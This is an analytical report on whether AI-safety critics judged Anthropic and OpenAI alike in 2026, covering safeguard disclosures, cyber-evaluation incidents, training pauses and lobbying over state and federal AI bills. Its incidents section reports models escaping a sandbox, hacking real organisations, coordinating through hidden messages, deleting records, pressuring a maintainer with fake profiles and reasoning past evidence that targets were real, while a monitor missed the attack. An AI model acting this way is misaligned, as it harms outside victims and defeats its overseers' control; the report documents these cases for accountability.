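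Even so, critics would be unwise to judge a disclosed failure as harshly as a hidden one. Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same problems, and The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have similar gaps that they haven't found or mentioned, in which case comparing known failures would make Anthropic look worse than it is.

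Anthropic should get credit for its honesty, though, not for its safeguards. Mowshowitz mostly kept the two separate. He said the company's arguments had made him less confident that the risk was low, and he was inclined to call it medium. He also thought its failures made OpenAI's look less extraordinary. But he devoted much more argument to one sentence in OpenAI's framework than to Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Of the comparisons so far, this one most supports the charge of leniency toward Anthropic, although it involves only one critic, and the gap was one of many failures described in a 186-page document.

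The critics also asked for different remedies. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a law that carries fines of up to $1 million per violation. After Anthropic's disclosure, Mowshowitz suggested that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust should at least use its power, so far unused, to order an outside review of the next Risk Report.

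## Were the 2026 hacking incidents judged alike?

Anthropic found no clear sign that anyone had misused its unfiltered models. But the hacking incidents that both companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 had victims. The companies announced the incidents nine days apart, so critics were judging both at the same time, when the technology was at the same stage.

### Two announcements in nine days

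Both companies test how well their models can hack by having them break into a made-up target and find a hidden piece of data. They turn off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models can do. The tests should run entirely in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from real systems.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models taking one of these tests had escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. A research prototype that it had never intended to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, played a smaller part.

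OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came five weeks later and was more alarming. It reported that copies of the prototype that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some copies wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part. Another hesitated for the same reason, then went ahead after a fellow copy gave it permission in a message. Together, the copies also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

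Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 July and described how Claude had broken into three organisations during exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, recognised that the company was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and then broke into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into another company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

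In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Its July search had missed the transcripts. Anthropic also revealed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the models got online | They broke out through a previously unknown software flaw | They used a connection that someone had left open by mistake |
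| Known victims | Hugging Face, plus accounts at other services, one of them a Modal Labs customer's | Three organisations, and more in the January case |
| Time until the company noticed | About ten days after the first outside break-in, and about eight weeks after staff first saw warning signs | About three months for the April case, and seven for the January one |
| How the company found out | A security alert, three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion | A search of old test records, which it began because of OpenAI's announcement |
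| First explanation | An unprecedented escape that needed a full review | Mostly an operational failure |

OpenAI's incident is more frightening evidence of what models will do, because its models overcame a barrier and cooperated without permission. Anthropic's incidents reflect worse on its supervision, because it left access open and noticed nothing for months. OpenAI's supervision was also poor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

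Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed the differences between the cases, all of them in its own favour. It pointed out that it had found the break-ins through its own review, that Claude hadn't needed a new flaw to get online, and that its newest model had stopped. These points were accurate, but Anthropic had started the review two days after OpenAI's announcement, and easy internet access excuses Claude more than it excuses Anthropic. The evidence about the newest model also weakened when Anthropic later re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript. It usually carried on with the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

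Meta had a similar incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test. This could be a useful control for Anthropic's case, because the cause was much the same and Meta has no special reputation for safety. But nobody seems to have compared how critics responded to the two incidents.

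### Had OpenAI crossed its own line?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, critics asked whether the prototype had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. For hacking, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

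Calvin told Nolan that it looked "awfully like" the prototype met this definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Johnston thought the prototype met the definition on a plain reading. He added that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and that the attack might not have involved the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly.

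On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed an upcoming model called Astra as Critical and described it as the first model to receive that label. So OpenAI evidently hadn't classed the prototype as Critical. The company had shut the prototype down by then, which made the question less urgent, but critics still didn't know why a model that had done all this didn't qualify.

These critics didn't ask the same of Anthropic, but they had good reason not to. They spoke before Anthropic's disclosure, and Anthropic had removed its references to cyberattacks from the RSP in February, so Claude had no equivalent threshold to cross. Claude had also used basic techniques on poorly defended systems, which is weak evidence of exceptional skill. As in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could hold OpenAI to a more specific promise than Anthropic's.

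### What the same people said about both

Mowshowitz discussed both companies in one post. He called OpenAI's case a total failure of alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and said the company had acted "profoundly incompetently". He was less severe about Anthropic, but thought it was "way, way too cavalier" about the causes. He suspected that Claude had rationalised its way into continuing, and considered this a milder alignment failure. He ranked Anthropic below OpenAI on containment, because OpenAI's models had at least needed to break out.

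His main complaint applied equally to both companies. Each had instructed a model to hack, lowered its safeguards, and left it unsupervised without first checking whether it could get out. He found this especially worrying because he considers them two of the most responsible AI companies.

This ranking fits what the companies had disclosed by then, though in one respect Mowshowitz may have been too hard on Anthropic. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have got online. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Claude had open internet access in all of them, which is more than Anthropic had said. He repeated the claim in his review of the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misaligned model. Mowshowitz responded, "are you sure you would notice?"

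In another respect he may have been too soft on Anthropic. He wrote that a clear test for OpenAI was whether it would scrap the model responsible and start again, and OpenAI did deactivate it. He doesn't seem to have set Anthropic the same test for Mythos 5, although some of Anthropic's partners were using that model without its hacking safeguards. He could defend the difference in early August, because Claude's behaviour looked less extreme, but Anthropic's September experiments made that harder. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer Claude models.

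Mowshowitz also credited OpenAI when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the hack had affected him viscerally and that the company had paused training. He called this a very good response and asked for more like it. He warned readers not to punish either company for disclosing its failures, but added that a company earns no credit for a disclosure it was forced to make. By that standard, Anthropic deserves somewhat more credit for coming forward, because Hugging Face had announced an intrusion before OpenAI disclosed the hack, whereas the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

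Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the paper on selective outrage under the name Siskind, surveyed the early reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He tentatively believed Altman about the training pause, and promised to "eat crow" if OpenAI had needed to stop its computers anyway. But he gave Amodei slightly more benefit of the doubt. Neither chief executive's name was on an open letter about slowing AI when Alexander first saw it. After Amodei's appeared, Alexander suggested two innocent reasons for the delay and congratulated him. He guessed that Altman's name was still missing because of politics, though he allowed that the innocent reasons might apply to Altman too. Some of this difference in treatment was justified, because Amodei had signed the letter.

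People on LessWrong sometimes resisted grouping the companies together. One commenter, who claimed to have warned both about the security of their tests, said their refusal to fix the problem was unjustifiable. Another replied that OpenAI's failure was little evidence about Anthropic's culture. The first commenter then limited the remarks about culture to OpenAI, but still said Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, because its system card described Mythos breaking out of sandboxes. Neither mentioned Claude's break-ins, so they were probably writing before 30 July. The objection was sound, since one company's failure doesn't prove another's, but Anthropic's tests had also been insecure for months.

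### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, so it thought Claude had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as part of the exercise. It based this judgment mainly on the reasoning Claude wrote during the tests.

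Within a week, another incident made the explanation look incomplete. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests. In the worst case, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) summarised it, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody could blame a misconfiguration.

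The model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking, as in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and said it planned to examine it separately.

Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 colleagues challenged Anthropic's explanation on 10 August. They asked whether Anthropic had any evidence besides Claude's written reasoning, and cited the company's finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) quoted its admission that Mythos 5 had recognised that its action would be an attack if the environment were real, and had "nonetheless convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. Anthropic mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results.

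A week later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed operational failures and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In September it called the two alignment problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

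The experiments on Mythos 5 were the most damaging to the July account. Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, varying the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer evidence that they were made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic still maintained that Claude had only pursued the tasks it was given and had never tried to hide its actions.

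Anthropic's statements to Congress didn't match this. It told Casar that the incidents weren't due to misalignment, and forum users reacted angrily. One called the account strained and said Anthropic had downplayed the incidents as much as it could without saying anything false. The same user cited the Frontier Compliance Framework as another case in which Anthropic technically met a government's demand while limiting outside scrutiny. Another user argued that a model that hacks accounts when its test is misconfigured is misaligned by definition. A third said that anyone who still saw Anthropic as more than a self-interested company should reconsider.

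Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly said that the statement was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding. Commenters praised him, and one thought his admission made the letter look like an isolated error. This is plausible because Anthropic was admitting to alignment problems on its own website. But a company should be at least as careful in a letter to Congress as in a blog post. It is also hard to know whether the forum would have accepted the same excuse from OpenAI.

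Most of this counts against the leniency explanation. The causes were unclear in August, so critics who favoured Anthropic could easily have accepted its account. Mowshowitz and many of the forum users didn't, and Anthropic's own research later supported them.

OpenAI's first account needed correcting too. The company later acknowledged that one of its teams had seen the models' messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in July hadn't understood what was happening. In September, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier "Wiki Incident", which changed his understanding of the timeline. He criticised Anthropic for interpreting its incidents too favourably and OpenAI for leaving out a relevant one.

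### Congress and the outside investigators

Members of Congress aren't part of the safety community, so their response offers a rough comparison. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that 29 lawmakers signed a letter to OpenAI and 22 signed one to Anthropic. The difference is small, and OpenAI's incident was more dramatic. The lawmakers asked both companies for detailed explanations and wanted Congress to hold hearings on both.

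Rep. Greg Casar was about equally dissatisfied with the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), he told each company on 2 September that its response was "insufficient" and that it had failed to release the logs he had requested. He accused both, in identical sentences, of not taking the incidents seriously enough.

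But by then he was also holding OpenAI up as an example, and Anthropic's reputation for safety didn't make his letter more lenient. He asked Anthropic whether it would publish a technical report as detailed as OpenAI's and hold back training runs until an outside review was complete, as OpenAI had. He added that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

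OpenAI was further ahead with its outside investigation. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control potentially untrustworthy AI systems. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood thought the models had been chasing a high score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme. Mowshowitz welcomed METR's involvement but regretted that the investigation would be short.

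At the end of August, Anthropic was still only planning a METR review. By September it had signed a generous agreement that let employees share confidential information and gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. For much of the summer, though, people could check OpenAI's account against an independent one, but had only Anthropic's own account of its break-ins. That was a legitimate reason to be more suspicious of Anthropic than of OpenAI in late August.

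### Who slowed down?

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

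OpenAI's pause was narrower than the framework's promise to "halt further development" might suggest, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements. OpenAI could reply that the promise applied only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it was now specifying them. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the new rules were strict enough to be adequate.

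OpenAI then made a larger sacrifice by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

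Between the two announcements, Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called the contrast "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Helen Toner, who voted to remove Altman while on OpenAI's board in 2023, saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for others. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but said market pressure would affect how long it lasted.

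Critics did credit OpenAI, including one with an obvious reason to distrust its leadership. Few of the named safety advocates seem to have blamed Anthropic for declining to pause. The sharpest questions came from Casar and from journalists such as Heath (2026), who asked in *Will Anthropic slow down?* what would make the company slow down before it sold shares to the public.

This might be leniency, but it might also be because many people in the community doubt that a company achieves much by pausing alone. Before either August announcement, Alexander argued that removing any one company would slow the field by less than 10 percent, and that its staff and computing power would probably go to rivals. He wanted companies to campaign for a coordinated slowdown instead. Someone who holds that view can welcome OpenAI's pause without demanding one from Anthropic.

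Critics also had incomplete information about Anthropic. On 31 August it revealed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents, along with some hacking tests. Some of that training was still on hold. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that the company had previously argued there was no immediate need to pause. Anthropic said it had used the time to install monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

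The two positions were compatible, since Anthropic could fix particular training environments without believing its models were too dangerous to develop. But it had let people think that only OpenAI was slowing down. OpenAI's pause covered its latest models generally, while Anthropic's covered only the riskier environments and may have lasted longer. Before either company's hacks became public, Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It might have received more credit in August if it had disclosed this then.

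OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, just as a model was approaching the top threshold for the first time. Critics had attacked Anthropic for changing its security standard shortly before the standard applied to Claude Opus 4. They had less to attack in OpenAI's announcement, because OpenAI said it wanted to build on the existing framework and hadn't yet published a weaker rule. If the new version drops the promise to halt development, critics' response can be fairly compared with their objections to version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP.

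Once both pauses were public, some commentators judged them together. The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon asked whether the pauses were a success for the open letter, and said that next time companies should slow down before losing control of a model. Adler told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

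By then both companies were releasing models again. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI preparing to release Astra with its strongest hacking abilities limited to trusted testers, while Anthropic updated its models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Mowshowitz had written in August that both companies seemed to be making good decisions about what to release. When Astra came out in September, he praised the model but objected that OpenAI's announcement made the evidence about Astra's alignment sound far less alarming than it was.

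## Was lobbying judged alike?

By late September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, the chief executives of both companies were publicly asking for regulation and independent tests of models before release. Outside experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), that both companies also seemed to want public favour and a say over their own safety rules. The safety community could also judge the companies by the positions they had taken on particular bills since 2024, which often differed.

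### California's two bills

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue those that broke the rules. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would drive companies out of California and that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments so that the state would punish companies whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce safety standards before anything had gone wrong. It also didn't want a new state agency. After the bill's author accepted some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) says that Anthropic publicly opposed the bill but doesn't mention Amodei's letter.

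Safety advocates criticised both companies' lobbying. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was a real bill. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, told Anthropic in *Asks for Anthropic* (2024) to stop advocating against good policy. He thought that Amodei was too optimistic about companies governing themselves and that Jack Clark, the co-founder who led Anthropic's policy work, was "clearly too anti-regulation". Others in the discussion objected to Anthropic's attempt to change SB 1047 so that it couldn't be enforced until harm had occurred.

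Stein-Perlman said he addressed his list to Anthropic because he considered it the best of the leading companies on safety and the most likely to listen. He said a list for any other company would have included most of the same requests "plus lots more". Counting his published demands would therefore make him seem harder on Anthropic than on companies he rated lower on safety.

In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, a narrower bill requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't formally oppose it, but in August it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. That would have let OpenAI comply through commitments it had already made.

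Anthropic did more for SB 53 than OpenAI did, but the law required little change from it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other leading companies already did. The political backlash was probably a greater burden than compliance. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of scaring people to capture its regulators. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) defended the company's support for SB 53 and listed many areas where it agreed with the Trump administration.

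### The subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of SB 53's supporters angered the safety community more than its position on the bill. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. It demanded his private messages about the company, including those with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

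Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop that restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting him. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had reason to ask who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. Calvin granted that OpenAI might have asked Encode about Musk's money in good faith. But he couldn't see what his messages about SB 53 had to do with the lawsuit, and he concluded that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate critics.

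Calvin went public in October. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Mowshowitz called the episode "paranoid lawfare" in the title of his account.

Anthropic isn't known to have done anything similar, so this case doesn't compare reactions to similar conduct. The difference in conduct is large, since a small nonprofit can spend much of its year's budget answering a subpoena. The subpoenas also complicate comparisons elsewhere in this report, because they gave two of the most active critics of both companies a personal grievance against OpenAI. Johnston's group later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and readers could reasonably wonder whether the subpoena had made it keener to find a violation. However, the argument about the disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework depends on the documents,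 not the group's motives.

### Campaign money

Anthropic and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also funded opposing sides in elections. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules for AI and opposes most state regulation. The group launched in August that year with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

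Brockman gave his own money, while Anthropic gave the company's. For anyone who objects to AI companies buying influence over the politicians who will regulate them, Anthropic's gift is the more direct example. But safety advocates have mostly objected to Leading the Future's goals, so they can consistently attack one gift and welcome the other. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence either way about favouritism. A better test would be whether they would defend a $20 million gift from OpenAI to a group they agreed with, but OpenAI hasn't made such a gift.

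There is one small sign that the money didn't prevent criticism of Anthropic. When Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, ran for Congress, Leading the Future chose him as its first target, and a group linked to Public First Action spent about $450,000 supporting him. Bores was among those who criticised Anthropic's draft bill when it leaked in October.

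### Asking Congress to override the states

Both companies have asked for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws, so it gives the best comparison. A company may want preemption because fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, or because it expects Congress to demand less than California does.

OpenAI was first to ask for relief from state AI rules. In March 2025, it told the White House that hundreds of pending state bills threatened to slow the industry down. It proposed that companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on safety get relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. In May, Altman told senators that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of regulations.

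Anthropic opposed the most extreme version of preemption, a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. But in the same 2025 statement, Amodei said the company's "longstanding position" was that a uniform federal approach would be better than a patchwork of state laws. So outsiders could already tell that Anthropic would accept preemption, but they didn't know what it would ask for in return.

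On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft was last edited on 29 September, two days after the Associated Press described Anthropic and OpenAI calling for regulation.

| | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Anthropic's draft, September 2026 |
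|---|---|---|
| State laws at stake | Rules on frontier model security, nearly all still proposals | Enacted laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois |
| What companies would do in return | Cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | Undergo outside evaluations and meet security requirements |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | A court order lasting 45 days, at the Commerce Department's request |
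| How the public learned of it | OpenAI published it | Politico obtained it |

Someone who saw these terms without the companies' names would probably prefer Anthropic's offer, because it included mandatory duties for companies. But accepting it would also have meant giving up more, because three large states had passed their laws by October 2026, whereas in March 2025 OpenAI was mostly asking Congress to head off laws that might never pass.

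### What the draft would have done

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the leading companies and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department.

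The department couldn't then stop the model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

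The most detailed criticism compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that both bills would preempt state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, but leave child-safety laws in place. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

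Hashim thought the draft offered too little in return. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer companies "the least bothersome audits". A court deciding whether to block a model would have to do so "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

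The department also couldn't set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible from a company whose co-founder thought AI might be fully improving itself within a year. But he thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research.

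When Obernolte and Trahan circulated an early version of their preemption bill in June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The safety community later held up the bill as better than Anthropic's, but this earlier criticism makes it harder to say that Anthropic's critics objected to its draft only because Anthropic had written it. Hashim also argued that the summer's hacking incidents had made stronger laws politically possible, so a compromise that might have looked reasonable in June was a poor opening offer in September.

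### Anthropic explains itself

Anthropic described the draft differently as the criticism grew. At first, a spokesperson told Politico that it represented the proposals in the company's June policy framework, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". In that framework, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The draft included this power, but Anthropic had made it very difficult to use.

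Within days Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave a longer reply. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would ultimately like. He admitted that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure companies could shut a model down. He defended the court process as a balance between acting fast and preventing abuse, comparing it with urgent orders against workplace or chemical hazards. The casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, he said, but it was probably time to reconsider them.

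Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered him point by point. Anthropic had said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz thought this one was nowhere near strong enough. He rejected the comparison with workplace hazards because regulators can weigh the costs and benefits of an ordinary danger but can't undo a permanent loss of control over AI. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court. He noted that even workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without warning the employer.

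Mowshowitz took the risk of abuse seriously, and Anthropic had reason to as well, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. He also said that the government had already made an improvised intervention against the company's Fable 5 model, damaging relations with American allies. Still, he thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first. In an earlier post, which Hashim quotes, he wrote that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

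This explains the draft well but does little to excuse it. A company that has suffered from arbitrary decisions can fairly ask for a court to review them, but that doesn't justify requiring the court to count the harm of stopping a model and not the harm of allowing it.

In December Amodei went further than Cimino. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had exceeded its task by turning some concepts into what looked like a complete bill. He also accepted that the preemption language was too broad. The Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) reported in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) that he promised Anthropic would support mandatory testing and audits, the same access for evaluators as for employees, and a waiting period to slow AI systems' self-improvement. He said federal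 law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

That is nearly the opposite of the draft, which would have stopped states from exceeding the federal rules on the subjects it covered. Yet Amodei said that Anthropic's position hadn't changed. His account is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's. If the team had misunderstood its task, one might expect Anthropic to have said so when Politico called, before the backlash. The spokesperson may not have known. Either way, Amodei says that AI could cause humanity to lose control of its future, but he hadn't read what his company was asking Congress to do about it.

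### The same critics on both companies

Calvin is about the best individual critic to check for a double standard between Anthropic and OpenAI. He campaigns on AI laws for a living, follows both companies closely, and had criticised each of them for its model releases and safety claims earlier in the year. OpenAI had also sent a deputy to his door, so if he favoured either company, it would be Anthropic.

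He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. He added the draft to a list of complaints about the company, which Amodei answered at length. He was about as harsh about the draft as when he accused OpenAI of intimidation, or when he said he had laughed out loud at an OpenAI executive's statement that the company had worked to improve SB 53.

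Calvin was slower to allege bad faith by Anthropic than he had been with OpenAI. He wrote that the preemption language in Anthropic's draft bill "appears intended" to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and he acknowledged that the draft had good provisions. This could reflect slight leniency, but the companies' acts were different. Demanding someone's private messages with legislators is better evidence of intent to intimidate than a badly balanced bill is of intent to endanger the public. Calvin's experience with OpenAI also gives him a reason to think worse of it that is unrelated to liking Anthropic. It is hard to explain why a critic inclined to protect Anthropic would have reacted to its draft this way.

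The companies also treated Calvin very differently. OpenAI subpoenaed him, while Amodei thanked him for his investigative work, called himself a fan of it and said that something would be wrong if companies as large as Anthropic didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. It is reasonable to think better of a company that replies to a critic than of one that subpoenas him. But thanking a critic is also an effective way to soften him, whether or not Amodei intended that.

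Mowshowitz had compared similar documents from the two companies a year and a half earlier, when both sent the White House suggestions for its AI plan. He disliked how far Anthropic had sidelined existential risk but found many of its details thoughtful. He treated OpenAI's submission, which contained the request for preemption, largely as jingoistic propaganda about beating China. He was clearly gentler on Anthropic, which seems justified because Anthropic had asked for more government testing of models, while OpenAI had asked for protection from state rules.

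Mowshowitz was harsher when Anthropic itself asked for preemption. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have overridden. He also called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had replied to Calvin in public. In August he had praised Altman just as readily for his candid response to the Hugging Face hack, so his praise for candid chief executives doesn't seem to depend on the company. He agreed that several of Anthropic's other decisions had required large sacrifices, and mentioned in passing that it still supported limits on chip exports to China while OpenAI was ceasing to.

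Anthropic probably drew the fiercer reaction on preemption itself. Safety advocates disliked OpenAI's 2025 request, but few seem to have felt betrayed by it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a firm "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" that was now on the defensive. This fits the explanation that Anthropic is held to a higher bar, but secrecy and timing also mattered, because a leak is more exciting than a published submission and the states had more to lose by October 2026.

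### What do lobbyists say in private?

Mikhail Samin, who runs a small nonprofit on AI governance, wrote on LessWrong that Clark differs from OpenAI's lobbyists in talking about alignment publicly, but that the two companies say much the same things about existential risk when they talk to government officials. If Samin is right, the safety community has been giving Anthropic credit for public statements that its lobbyists don't repeat to officials.

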